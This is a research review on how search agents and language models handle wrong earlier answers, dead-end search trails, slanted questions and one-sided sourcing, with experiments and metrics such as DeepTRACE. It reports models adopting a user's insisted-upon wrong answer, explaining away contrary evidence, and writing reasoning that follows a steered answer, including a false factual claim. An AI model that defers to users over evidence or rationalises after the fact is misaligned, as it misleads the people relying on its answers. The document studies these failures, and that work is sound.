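One of its worlds asks which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead from the event to a delegation, then to the curator, Dagny Hollman, and finally to Cobalt Laboratories. Another trail starts from the organising committee and ends at Meridian Analytics, which has no connection to the answer. Xiao and Yu added up to ten invented search steps along this dead end to the agent's history, as if it had already taken them. They then told it to continue, with 12 new calls.

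The control was a neutral history of ten searches for irrelevant documents from the same world. It had the same format and almost the same length. An agent counted as having switched to the right trail if at least one of its new searches returned mostly documents from that trail.

Without any history, every model switched in every run. Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of runs after the neutral history and 23.5% after the dead end. A long history alone therefore lowered its switching rate by 13 points, and the content of the dead end lowered it by a further 63.5. For seven other models, the dead end lowered the rate by between 3.6 and 17.4 points, and the neutral history did not lower it. Neither history lowered MiniMax's rate. Fable 5 was not tested because its safety filter blocks invented tool histories.

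Psychologists call a similar tendency in people the sunk-cost effect, and one explanation is that people feel responsible for an investment they have already made. The agents' behaviour doesn't seem to depend on responsibility. Xiao and Yu described identical steps either as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant, and detected no difference in any of the ten models. For a builder, this means that one agent's notes on a failed search may hold back the next agent as well. (The steps appeared as a short written summary in this comparison, so the result may not carry over to a full history of tool calls.)

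Invented histories may exaggerate how often agents persist with a dead end in ordinary use. Xiao and Yu also let agents do their own searching, but rigged the first five searches to favour the dead end. Only 25 of Qwen3-Next's 200 runs reached a sixth search, and 24 of those switched. Opus 5 reached it in 199 runs and switched in 85% of them. Qwen3-Next's main problem here was stopping too soon. Both experiments measure what agents searched for, so they don't show how final answers were affected.

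### Locating the faulty stage on harder questions

The documents in Xiao and Yu's worlds are typically about 17 words long, which makes the models' failures after opening one more striking. But the test doesn't measure whether an agent would find a clause deep in a forty-page policy, and its worlds are too small to require the long searches that agents do in practice.

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) applied a similar diagnosis to six open-weight agents on BrowseComp-Plus, all using the same tools and search engine. They call an error a retrieval gap if the agent never retrieved a gold document, and a utilization gap if it retrieved one and still failed. Retrieval gaps made up between 52% and 64% of errors for five of the six agents, compared with 3.8% for the GPT-5.5 agent that Hamidi Rad and colleagues studied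 on the same benchmark.

Agents with similar scores can need different fixes. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 68.6% of questions correctly and Kimi K2.6 answered 69.2%, but most of DeepSeek's errors were retrieval gaps and most of Kimi's were utilization gaps. The agents shared a search engine, so differences in how much they found must come largely from their queries. Better queries should help DeepSeek more, while Kimi needs to make better use of what it finds.

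Agents can also fix on a wrong idea without a hint. For one question, they had to identify a state from several clues, including a border with a region of a neighbouring country, and name its bird. GLM 5.1 misread the border clue as allowing a state outside the United States and settled on Uttarakhand in India. It then explained away the clues that didn't fit and answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 checked candidate states one by one and found the right answer, the mountain bluebird of Idaho.

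Naming candidates in queries may still help agents. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, classified the queries in BrowseComp runs by whether they investigated a specific candidate and by how often the agent changed direction. Runs that focused on candidates but rarely changed direction succeeded 25% of the time, and runs that changed direction often but seldom tested a candidate succeeded 26% of the time. Success was highest when agents both tested candidates and changed direction often. These are correlations, and easier questions may allow agents to search in a more orderly way.

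Zhou and colleagues attribute about 78% of failed BrowseComp runs to the exploration stage. *SearchAuditor* (2026) seems to contradict this, because it attributes 77.2% of search-agent failures to how agents handled what they had retrieved. Its largest category is candidate mismanagement, at 27.2% of failures. The correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 35.6% of those cases. In many of the others, the agent may have held on to a wrong candidate and therefore never searched for the right one. Such a run could be classified as a search failure, because the right answer was never retrieved, or as a handling failure, because the agent's first mistake was keeping the wrong candidate.

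Labels for whole runs need the same caution. *Lost in the Maze* (2025) uses a language model to detect what it calls confirmation bias. The model receives the correct answer and the agent's queries, and flags the run if at least half of the tool calls pursued the same wrong answer. This picks out searches worth checking, but it could also flag an agent that spent most of its calls disproving a user's wrong guess.

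## Checking whether a model corrects its own earlier mistake

Pagadala and colleagues tested whether a model gives up its own wrong answer once it has the right evidence. They first turned off search and gave models a fixed set of passages, changing only whether a wrong answer was already in the conversation. Each model got its own wrong answer, so the test resembles the employee asking the assistant to check a refund rule that it has already got wrong.

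### The same passages, with and without an earlier answer

The team put all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions to four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Nvidia's Nemotron, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Each model answered every question once without documents. If it committed to a wrong answer, the team used that answer as the model's hint for that question. The model then answered again at four levels of evidence.

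| Evidence | What the model received |
|---|---|
| None | No passages |
| Neutral | Passages on the topic that contain neither the right answer nor the hinted one |
| Partial | Passages from documents that the benchmark marks as evidence, but without the right answer, topped up with neutral text |
| Complete | Passages from all the marked documents, including one that states the right answer |

The neutral and partial texts matched the complete text in length to within 10%, so length can't explain the differences between them.

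At each level, the model saw either no hint or a hint in one of three wordings. In the hedged version, the model's own earlier turn gave the answer as a best guess and added "but I'm not sure". In the confident version, that turn stated the answer flatly. In the third, the user claimed to be certain of the answer and asked the model to confirm it. The passages and their order stayed the same across all four conditions.

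The test covered 1,843 model-question pairs, drawn from 709 questions. Every pair had three conditions without evidence (the fourth, with no hint, was the original screening) and four with complete evidence. Neutral text was available for 1,839 pairs and partial text for 1,602, each adding four conditions per pair. The total was 1,843 × 7 + 1,839 × 4 + 1,602 × 4 = 26,665 test conditions.

### What the mistake cost when the answer was in the text

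The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost with complete evidence, compared with the same passages and no hint. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Model | Questions | Confident earlier answer | Insisting user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 523 | 16.1 (12.2 to 19.9) | 32.9 (28.7 to 37.3) |
| gpt-oss | 493 | 2.0 (0.2 to 4.1) | 12.6 (9.5 to 15.8) |
| Gemma | 542 | 1.1 (0.2 to 2.2) | 2.4 (1.1 to 3.9) |
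| Qwen3.5 | 285 | 0.0 (−3.2 to 3.2) | 3.5 (0.0 to 7.4) |

A model that weighed its earlier answer fairly would lose no accuracy in the middle column, because it produced that answer without documents and seeing it again gives it no new information. Three of the four models came close to this, but Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2%.

Models pick their words partly at random, so some answers would have changed between runs even without a hint. The table counts only the difference between the 102 correct answers Nemotron lost and the 18 it gained, which cancels out most of this chance variation.

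Nemotron and gpt-oss failed in different ways when the user insisted on a wrong answer. Nemotron gave the user's answer on 166 of the 383 questions it had answered correctly without a hint. Gpt-oss lost 67 correct answers, but it gave the user's answer on only 19 of those questions. It abstained on 34, gave a different wrong answer on 12 and gave no single answer on 2. Some of those abstentions may be a response to the request, because a model asked to confirm a claim may reply only that it can't.

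On the 122 questions that all four models shared, Nemotron repeated a confident earlier answer 25 times, compared with four times for Qwen3.5, three for gpt-oss and once for Gemma, so harder questions don't explain its weakness. But each model had its own wrong answer to each question, and some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

The evidence affected accuracy far more than the hint did. Replacing neutral text with complete text raised accuracy by 87.3 points when the hint was hedged, 83.4 when it was confident and 75.1 when the user insisted. A large gain was almost guaranteed, because the neutral text omits the right answer by design, so models given it are hardly ever correct. The more informative result is Nemotron's smaller gain when the user insisted, which was only 40.4 points, compared with 82 to 94 for the other models.

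The passages labelled "complete" also contain the right answer without necessarily proving it, since many of the questions take several steps. A model could then have some reason to return to its earlier guess. In a smaller test, Pagadala and colleagues used excerpts that an AI reviewer had judged decisive, and only 1 of 156 responses given after a wrong hint repeated it. But those hints were hedged, and Nemotron adopted hedged hints only 7.5% of the time in the main test too, so the better excerpts can't fully explain the low rate.

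### When the text leaves the question open

All four models repeated themselves much more with less evidence. The figures are the shares of responses that gave the hinted answer after a confident earlier answer.

| Model | No evidence | Neutral | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 96.6% | 88.9% | 75.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss | 71.6% | 63.0% | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| Gemma | 94.8% | 50.0% | 29.3% | 0.6% |
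| Qwen3.5 | 95.4% | 37.9% | 26.2% | 2.1% |

Repeating an answer without evidence against it isn't necessarily a fault. It is more worrying that the earlier answer led models to answer some questions when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when it had neutral text and no hint. When its own confident answer was added to the conversation, with no new information about the questions, it still abstained on 190 of them, but it gave the hinted answer on 160 and another wrong answer on 31.

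The insisting user had the opposite effect on two models. With neutral text, gpt-oss abstained 41.3 points more often than without a hint, and Qwen3.5 21.1 points more often. Nemotron rarely abstained under any wording. It gave an answer in 98.6% of its responses to neutral text, so a candidate named in a hint could easily become its final answer.

### Who spoke, and in what words

The main test changed both the speaker and the wording, so Pagadala and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison while Qwen3.5 and Nemotron were searching. The agents adopted a user's hedged guess 5.7 points more often than their own (interval 2.2 to 9.2), but the wording of the two guesses still differed slightly. When the user's turn contained exactly the words the model had used, the difference was 7 points for each model, but in opposite directions, so the average was zero (interval −6 to 6).

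Research on confidence suggests that models may favour their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models reported more confidence in an answer when it was presented as their own than when the same kind of answer was presented as the user's. Deference to users would predict the reverse. However, higher reported confidence in an answer does not necessarily make a model more likely to keep it as its final answer.

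The answer the second speaker gives may matter more than who either speaker is. In *Not One Belief* (2026), small, older models kept nearly all their wrong answers when the user just asked again. When the user said only "I think that's wrong", their answers became unstable but didn't move towards the truth. Stating the correct answer fixed many errors, whether or not the user also said that the model was wrong, but stating a plausible wrong answer overturned many correct ones. A model that accepts a user's correction may therefore just be copying the answer it was given, so a fair test has to include false corrections as well as true ones.

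### The same mistakes during a search

When agents have to find the evidence themselves, a wrong hint can change which mistake they make without making them less accurate. Pagadala and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 and Nemotron as search agents on 100 questions, with a hedged wrong answer in the model's own earlier turn. The share of runs ending in that answer rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 29% to 26%, while Nemotron's rose from 13% to 19%.

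Nemotron rarely answered correctly even without the hint. The share of its runs that ended in some failure other than the hinted answer fell from 84% without the hint to 60% with it, mostly because the hinted wrong answer replaced other failures. Accuracy rose by 6 points, which is not much larger than the 4-point change from rerunning Qwen3.5 with nothing altered.

Ten Qwen3.5 runs ended in the hinted answer. The search returned the gold page in eight of them, but the agent opened it in only three. In the 21 Nemotron runs that ended in the hinted answer, the search never returned the gold page. The agent never opened the gold page in most of these runs, so they can't show whether reading it would have changed the agent's answer.

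### Listing a page and delivering its text

To find out, the team compared four versions of the search. The first, already described, put the gold page at the top of the agent's first results. The second put the decisive passage in the system message, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. The third put a neutral passage there instead, and the fourth left the search unchanged. In each version, Qwen3.5 ran on 25 questions and Nemotron on 26, once with the hint and once without. The table shows differences in accuracy, in points.

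| Comparison | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Gold page first, against an unaided search | +22.0 (6.0 to 38.0) | +10.0 (−4.1 to 25.0) |
| Decisive passage, against an unaided search | +57.1 (42.6 to 70.0) | +26.0 (10.0 to 42.0) |
| Decisive passage, against gold page first | +34.7 (16.3 to 53.2) | +18.0 (0.0 to 36.5) |
| Decisive passage, against neutral passage | +51.0 (35.4 to 66.0) | +22.4 (7.7 to 40.0) |

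Delivering the passage clearly helped both agents, though the intervals are wide because there were so few questions. The last row matters most for explaining the gain because both versions in it put extra text in the same place. The gain must therefore come from what the passage contained.

When the gold page was listed first, the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. That was still more often than in unaided searches, where Nemotron opened one in 19% of runs without the hint and 8% with it, and Qwen3.5 in 24% and 32%. When the passage is delivered in the system message, the agent doesn't have to open a page or find the relevant lines in a long one. Models may also give extra weight to text in the system message, which would make delivery look somewhat better than having the agent read the same passage on a page it had opened.

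### Agents that never answer

When given the decisive passage, Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs and searched about half as often as in the other versions. Nemotron was correct in only 21 of 52 runs, mainly because it often failed to finish. In 19 runs, it used up its search budget without answering and returned no text even after the team withdrew the search tool and asked for a final answer. Of the 26 answers that the scoring program could read, 21 were correct.

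Nemotron could evidently understand these passages, because it answered correctly 93 of 104 times when given the same passages and questions without a search tool. The set-ups differed in other ways too. In the failed searches, the model gave no answer, but a builder who saw only those searches might conclude that it had kept its old one.

Missing answers can also make a model appear to have stopped repeating a mistake. In this experiment's unaided searches, Nemotron repeated the wrong hint in none of 25 runs, compared with 21 of 100 earlier runs. But 68% of those 25 runs ended without a readable answer. The team had also turned off the model's extended reasoning and cut the length of its replies to a quarter, so the two figures aren't comparable.

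A scoring program can mark a readable, correct answer wrong because of its formatting. Nemotron sometimes put its answer line in bold type, which the program rejected. Accepting those lines raises its correct answers from 21 to 25. In a separate test with a small model, all 800 responses contained the right answer, but the program scored only 154 of 400 as correct without a wrong hint and none of 400 with one. Many responses included a source marker, which the prompt had requested, and the program counted it as part of the answer. The model added the marker more often when there was a hint, so the hint appeared to reduce accuracy. Reading twenty of the responses marked wrong would have been enough to catch the error.

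### Reasoning that follows a first answer

The intervention runs had extended reasoning turned off, so they don't show whether a model that reasons at length would do better. Writing out the steps could help the model notice that the evidence contradicts its answer, but it could also lead the model to explain the evidence away.

In the test with decisive excerpts, only one of the 156 responses repeated its hint, and it did the latter. The question asked who wrote a university article that quoted a certain researcher. The excerpts named the article's author and included a biography of the researcher that didn't give the researcher's name. Qwen3.5 treated the biography as a description of the person in its hint, although it noted that the institutions didn't match. It then dismissed the request for the article's author as a mistake and gave the hinted name.

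Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for this pattern across thousands of multiple-choice questions. They first recorded the probability a model gave to each option when it answered immediately, and treated those probabilities as its belief. They measured the strength of the belief by its entropy:

entropy = −(1 / log n) × (p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

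Here n is the number of options and each p is the probability of one option. The result is 1 when all the options are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. With four options at 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, it is about 0.12.

Then they had the model reason before answering. They mainly studied Mistral 7B on commonsense questions. When its belief was strong, it tended to write less, explain its favoured option more and give fewer reasons for rejecting the others. It also tended to keep its answer, whether right or wrong. Its accuracy on these questions was 71.1% without written reasoning and 69.0% with it. On mathematical word problems, where working through the steps can produce information the model didn't have at the start, accuracy rose from 21.7% to 34.3%.

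These are correlations, and a strong belief is often correct, so a model may have good reason to keep it. A second experiment comes closer to testing correction. Wan, Jia and Li gave Mistral reasoning that another model had written in support of a different answer. Mistral accepted its conclusion 83% of the time when its own belief was weak and 51% when it was strong. A confident reader who followed Bayes' rule would also show some resistance, so the gap alone doesn't prove bias.

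In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) could usually predict the final answers of five small models from each model's internal activity just before it wrote its first word of reasoning. Prediction was weakest on logical deduction, the task where reasoning improved accuracy most. When they pushed that activity towards the opposite answer while the model was writing, the answer often flipped and the reasoning changed to suit it, in one case by falsely stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

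### Models trained to reason at length

The models in those two studies are small and write only short explanations. Training on problems with checkable answers teaches newer reasoning models to work at length and reconsider before they reply. Cox and colleagues tried their intervention on one of these newer models and could rarely flip its answers.

Models that reconsider an answer usually keep it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on mathematics problems and marked each point where a model had reached an answer but kept reasoning. More than 90% of these continuations did not change the answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The extra reasoning raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

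Those percentages make correction look rarer than it is, because many first answers were already right. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 75% of problems and further reasoning raises accuracy by 3 percentage points. The model has then corrected a net 3 of every 25 errors, or 12%.

Counting only the wrong first answers gives a better measure. Shen and Yao (2026) did this in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, using Qwen3-8B on three sets of questions. After full reasoning, the model repeated between 26% and 62% of the wrong answers it had given immediately, and a model ten times larger repeated between 32% and 59%. So on two of the three sets, reasoning changed most wrong answers, though not always to the right one.

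Shen and Yao also found that a model sometimes favours a later answer over its first. When Qwen3-8B had changed its answer partway through, they asked it to choose between the earlier answer and the final one, without saying which was which. It chose the final one more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer in 6.7% of cases on one set of questions and never on another. It seems to favour whichever answer it reasoned about longest.

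Doubt in the written reasoning is a poor sign that a model will change its answer. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai et al., 2026) examined 293 failed attempts at on-screen spatial puzzles by three large open-weight models. Doubt about the decisive mistake appeared in the reasoning in 89.4% of attempts, but the model dropped the mistake in only 7.5%. In 58 attempts, the model worked out the correct solution, but in 36 of those it went back to its first idea. The sample contains only failures, so it excludes attempts in which a model doubted its mistake, corrected it and succeeded. The 7.5% therefore doesn't measure how often these models correct themselves.

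The best evidence that reasoning protects a model from its own mistakes comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025). In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, they had models keep a running total over many turns and rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made at turn 100, including the largest models. Asking the models to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. But Qwen3 models with extended reasoning turned on were no less accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong.

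Where the wrong answer appeared may explain why this result differs from those of Kang and colleagues and Ding and colleagues. In Sinha's experiment, the wrong answer was in an earlier turn, and the models' reasoning didn't refer back to it. In the other two studies, the model had just reached the answer in the same stretch of reasoning and was still building on it. An assistant that has to reconsider something it said earlier is closer to Sinha's case. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly. The running total is also easy to recompute from scratch, whereas a search agent would have to find its evidence again.

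Recovery also depends on the type of problem. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but less often than ordinary models on LogiQA2, a logic test. Deciding which of two refund policies is in force takes little computation, so gains measured on mathematics may not carry over to it.

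A long search may also make a model check its work less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that reasoning models started fewer checks of their own work when the context contained extra text, and that those checks were less effective. Telling the model to check everything again improved its accuracy, but this helped more without the extra text. Sinha and colleagues reduced the effect of old errors in ordinary models by deleting the earlier turns. An assistant asked to recheck its thirty-day answer may therefore do better in a new conversation that contains the question and the policy pages but not the answer.

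## Auditing answers to slanted and contested questions

A tester can check an assistant's answer about a refund deadline against the company's policy. No document settles whether cities should ban bottled water, so a tester can't mark an answer right or wrong. An auditor can still check which arguments the answer gives and whether its sources contain what it attributes to them. An answer can pass either check and fail the other. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) notes that an answer may faithfully restate a one-sided set of sources and still score well on RAGAS, which measures faithfulness to the sources, relevance to the question and retrieval quality.

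### Turning an answer into two grids

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) based the eight measures in *DeepTRACE* on a usability study in which participants identified 16 common failures of AI search products. Browser scripts copy the answer, its citations and its source list from each product's website. GPT-5 then splits the answer into statements and marks each one as relevant or as filler, such as a remark that the question is a good one. On debate questions, it also labels each statement as agreeing with the view implied in the question, disagreeing with it, or neutral. It rates how confident the whole answer sounds from 1 to 5.

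Next, the audit fills in two grids with one row per statement and one column per source. In the citation grid, C(i, j) is 1 if statement i cites source j and 0 otherwise. In the support grid, F(i, j) is 1 if the text of source j supports statement i, whether or not statement i cites it. Most of the measures come from counting cells in these grids. The last column of the table uses an example from the paper, an answer with seven statements (six relevant), five sources and seven citations.

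| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | 0 if the answer has at least one statement on each side, otherwise 1 | 3 for, 2 against: 0 |
| Unsupported statements | relevant statements that no listed source supports / relevant statements | 1/6 |
| Source necessity | sources needed to support every supported statement / listed sources | 3/5 |
| Citation accuracy | sum of C(i, j) × F(i, j) / sum of C(i, j) | 4/7 |
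| Citation thoroughness | sum of C(i, j) × F(i, j) / sum of F(i, j) | 4/10 |

The example contains two kinds of citation error. Statement 3 cites two sources, but none of the five listed sources supports it, so the claim itself is in doubt. Statement 6 is supported by one of the listed sources but cites another that doesn't support it, so only the citation is wrong. Both errors lower citation accuracy, but only statement 3 counts as unsupported.

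The audit also used GPT-5 to decide whether a source supports a statement, about 80,000 times. People made 100 of the same decisions, and the correlation between their labels and GPT-5's was 0.62, which Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. The correlation for the confidence ratings was 0.72. Venkit and colleagues give no such figure for the "agree" and "disagree" labels, which the one-sidedness score depends on. They also couldn't download about 15% of the listed pages, mostly because of paywalls or dead links, and left them out. A statement whose only support is behind a paywall can therefore count as unsupported.

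Source necessity should expose padding, meaning pages that add nothing to the others, but it can miss copied pages when computed with Hopcroft–Karp, the algorithm that Venkit and colleagues name for it. The algorithm pairs each source with a different statement that it supports and counts the pairs. If two pages carry the same text and both support the same two statements, it counts both pages as necessary, although either would be enough. In a very long answer, it can pair nearly every source that supports anything. An auditor who wants to detect copied pages should instead look for the smallest set of sources that supports the same statements.

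### Search products in August 2025

Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine products or modes and reported results as of 27 August 2025. They took 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed the other 135. The table covers five deep-research modes, which write whole reports, and GPT-5's ordinary web search. An answer counts as "overconfident" if it was one-sided and had the highest confidence rating.

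| Product | Sources listed | Statements | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 141.6 | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 52.7 | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 30.1 | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 web search | 13.5 | 34.9 | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
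| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 23.9 | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 36.7 | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% |

All six systems were one-sided on more than half of the debate questions, but few of those one-sided answers sounded very confident. Copilot's answers were almost always one-sided but never overconfident. By contrast, Perplexity's ordinary search was one-sided on over 83% of debate questions and sounded very confident in more than 90% of its answers. Readers are more likely to look for the other side after a hedged answer than after a confident one, so an audit should report how confident answers sound as well as how balanced they are.

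With 168 questions, a rate near 55% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±7.5 points. GPT-5's lead over YouChat and Perplexity could therefore be due to chance, while Copilot's rate is clearly higher. *Factual Yet One-Sided* estimates this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing topics at random, with replacement, and recalculating the scores each time. Drawing whole topics makes sense because questions on the same topic, such as nuclear power, are not independent tests of a system.

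Products that listed more sources did not reliably support their statements better. YouChat listed three times as many sources as GPT-5 deep research but cited only a third of them, and its share of unsupported statements was six times as high. The two products with the shortest lists had even higher shares of unsupported statements, so the table doesn't show that extra sources do harm. The products also use different models and search engines, so measuring the effect of more sources on YouChat would require varying the number within YouChat.

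Some of the support figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's average answer had about six citations (30.1 statements at 0.2 citations each), and at 58% accuracy three or four of them were correct. Every correct citation belongs to a supported statement. But only 22.5% of the statements, about seven, counted as relevant. If 97.5% of those lacked support, the average answer had 0.2 supported relevant statements. Most of the correct citations would then belong to irrelevant statements, although Venkit and colleagues told the judge that sentences with citations are almost always relevant. The GPT-5 deep-research column also has exactly 87.5% for relevance, source necessity and citation thoroughness, and the text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% instead of 50.3%. The unsupported-statement rates need checking before anyone uses them to choose a product.

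Institutions can run audits like this on their own systems. In *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*, Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues (2026) audited Apertus, a retrieval system at the United Nations International Computing Centre. They built a sycophancy test from politically framed questions and released the evaluation code for others to reuse.

### How one sentence makes an answer balanced

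The one-sidedness score depends on whether the answer includes an opposing statement, not on how much space or weight that statement gets. An answer with forty statements for a ban on bottled water and one against it scores the same as an answer with twenty of each.

This gives long answers an advantage. Suppose each statement has the same small chance p of opposing the question's view, independently of the others. An answer of n statements then has no opposing statement with probability

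(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each statement independently has a 1% chance of supporting the opposing side, an answer of 24 statements, Gemini's average length, has a 79% chance of containing no opposing statements. For an answer of 142 statements, the average for GPT-5 deep research, the chance is only 24%. Working backwards from the published rates gives about 0.9 opposing statements per hundred for Gemini and 0.4 for GPT-5. Independence is a crude assumption, because opposing points often come together in one paragraph. But the calculation shows that GPT-5 could have the better score because it wrote six times as much, even if it gave the other side a smaller share of its text.

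Labelling errors also matter more in longer answers. If the judge wrongly labels one statement in 200 as opposing, about half of all fully one-sided answers of 142 statements will appear balanced. Long answers therefore need unusually accurate labels, but no human check of these labels has been published.

One pair of answers shows how hard the labelling can be. Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5 deep research why we should ban bottled water, and separately why we should not. Each answer mostly supported the side its question implied. Yet the answer against a ban also included a statement that a ban's purpose is to reduce plastic waste and a concession that bottled water has a real environmental impact. If the judge labels either one as an argument for a ban, the formula scores the answer as balanced, although Venkit and colleagues present it as an example of one-sidedness.

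Another problem is that both questions ask for reasons on one side. Someone preparing for a debate may want that, but the same answer could mislead someone deciding how to vote, and the score can't distinguish these cases. It also can't distinguish accepting a question's premise from correcting it. For example, one debate question asks why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. An answer would count as one-sided whether it accepted that premise throughout, rejected it throughout, or made only neutral statements.

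Reporting the shares of agreeing, disagreeing and neutral statements would preserve most of the information lost in the score. But these shares have no ideal value, since an even split on a settled question would be false balance. *DeepTRACE* also doesn't test whether an answer is correct, so an auditor has to judge separately how much support each side deserves.

### How a question's premise affects retrieval

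Slanted search results may cause a slanted answer. Many retrieval systems rank passages by how close they are in meaning to the question, and *FVA-RAG* (2025) argues that this can favour passages that share the question's premise. A user who asks why a supplement prevents colds is likely to get pages that explain how it might, while a trial that found no effect may rank lower because it offers no such explanation. Unlike in the experiments with hints, the user hasn't proposed an answer, but the question assumes that the supplement works.

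*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) examines this problem at the reranking stage, where a second model reorders the search engine's first results. It used 2,728 questions that contained a misconception. For each question, at least one of the first 100 passages contained the correcting fact, so a reranker that left the fact out had ranked it too low. A standard reranker had to pass on ten passages to include the correction as often as a reranker designed for slanted questions did with five.

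The comparison shows how much better a reranker can do on slanted questions, but not how much the slant itself worsened the ranking, because both rerankers received the same wording. Measuring that effect would require ranking the same 100 passages for a neutral version of each question.

Qile Wan, Davide Venditti and colleagues investigate the effect for scientific claims in *Retrieving Facts or Reinforcing Beliefs?*. They identified a problem that is summarised in the description of a Monash University project building on their work, *Retrieving evidence not reassurance*. Retrieval systems can systematically prefer evidence that confirms a query's framing and retrieve too little that refutes it. The project plans to pair neutral and leading health questions, each with supporting and refuting evidence from medical abstracts or systematic reviews. It will measure the balance of the retrieved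 evidence and of the answer separately, and compare both with the underlying literature. With separate scores, a builder could tell whether retrieval or the written answer needs repair, and the comparison with the literature avoids rewarding false balance.

Models can also follow a question's premise without retrieving anything. In *Confirmation, Framing, and Position Biases in LLM Responses*, Ermakova, Firsov and Kamps (2026) ran controlled prompting experiments on open models from the Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, Olmo and Llama families. The models tended to reinforce premises in the user's question, to favour items that came first or stood out, and to change their conclusions when positive wording replaced negative wording. An auditor who finds a slanted answer should therefore also ask the model the same question with retrieval turned off.

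### Fifteen questions on one topic

A user who keeps asking about a contested topic may get answers that contradict each other. Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025), in *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, tested this with 1,180 conversations of 15 turns each on 12 subjects, including vaccines, nutrition and data privacy. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and 30% to 40% of them asked for counter-evidence, criticised research methods, posed hypotheticals or raised trade-offs. At each turn, the model being tested wrote a search query, received the top 20 pages from Google and the conversation so far, and answered. GPT-4o then labelled the answer as supportive, critical, balanced or unclear.

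Ratnakar and Raghavendra counted how many times the label changed from one turn to the next, out of a possible 14. They also calculated a source re-use rate. For every turn after the first, they took the share of its sources that had already appeared in the conversation, and averaged these shares. The table gives the results at the least random setting. More random settings barely changed them.

| Model | Stance changes per conversation | Source re-use rate | Confidence |
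|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.4 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

A changed label doesn't always mean that the model's position changed. A model that has praised a policy should still give a critical answer when asked for the best evidence against it. Label changes are even harder to interpret because the judge's instructions define "supportive" as agreeing with the question's premise. Suppose one question assumes that coffee protects the heart and the next assumes that coffee harms it. A model that consistently answers that coffee is protective will agree with the first premise and dispute the second, so its label changes. A model that agrees with both premises contradicts itself, but its label stays the same. Elsewhere, the paper describes the label as the answer's stance on the main topic, which would avoid this problem.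 The meaning of the counts therefore depends on which definition the judge applied.

Conversations with more re-use also had more stance changes (a correlation of 0.43) and higher confidence (0.63). Ratnakar and Raghavendra conclude that re-use causes the instability, because a model with few distinct sources relies more on how the user words the question. But they never varied re-use while holding everything else constant. A model that writes similar queries at every turn will get many of the same pages back, and may follow the user's wording for unrelated reasons.

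The correlation also appears to pool three very different models. Gemini was low on both re-use and stance changes, while GPT-4o-mini was high on both. A rough calculation from the models' published averages and standard deviations gives a pooled correlation of about 0.56 even if re-use and stance changes were unrelated within each model. The reported correlation is lower, so heavier re-use may even have gone with fewer stance changes within a model. Ratnakar and Raghavendra don't report a separate correlation for each model, which would show whether it did.

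Their summary measure, the Chameleon Score, can't serve as independent support, because re-use is one of its ingredients:

score = √((S² + K² + R²) / 3)

S is the share of turns at which the stance changed, K is the average confidence at those turns, and R is the source re-use rate. An assistant that never changes its stance and cites the same sound medical guideline throughout would have an S of 0 and an R of 1. K would add nothing because there would be no turns to average. The score would be √(1/3), or 0.58, which Ratnakar and Raghavendra would class as a severe reliability problem.

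An experiment could test their explanation by giving one model the same questions twice, once with the same few pages at every turn and once with new pages of similar content and quality. It would also have to vary the order of the questions. Ratnakar and Raghavendra kept the order fixed and note that grouping questions from the same side might affect the number of stance changes.

### What slanted searches do to people's beliefs

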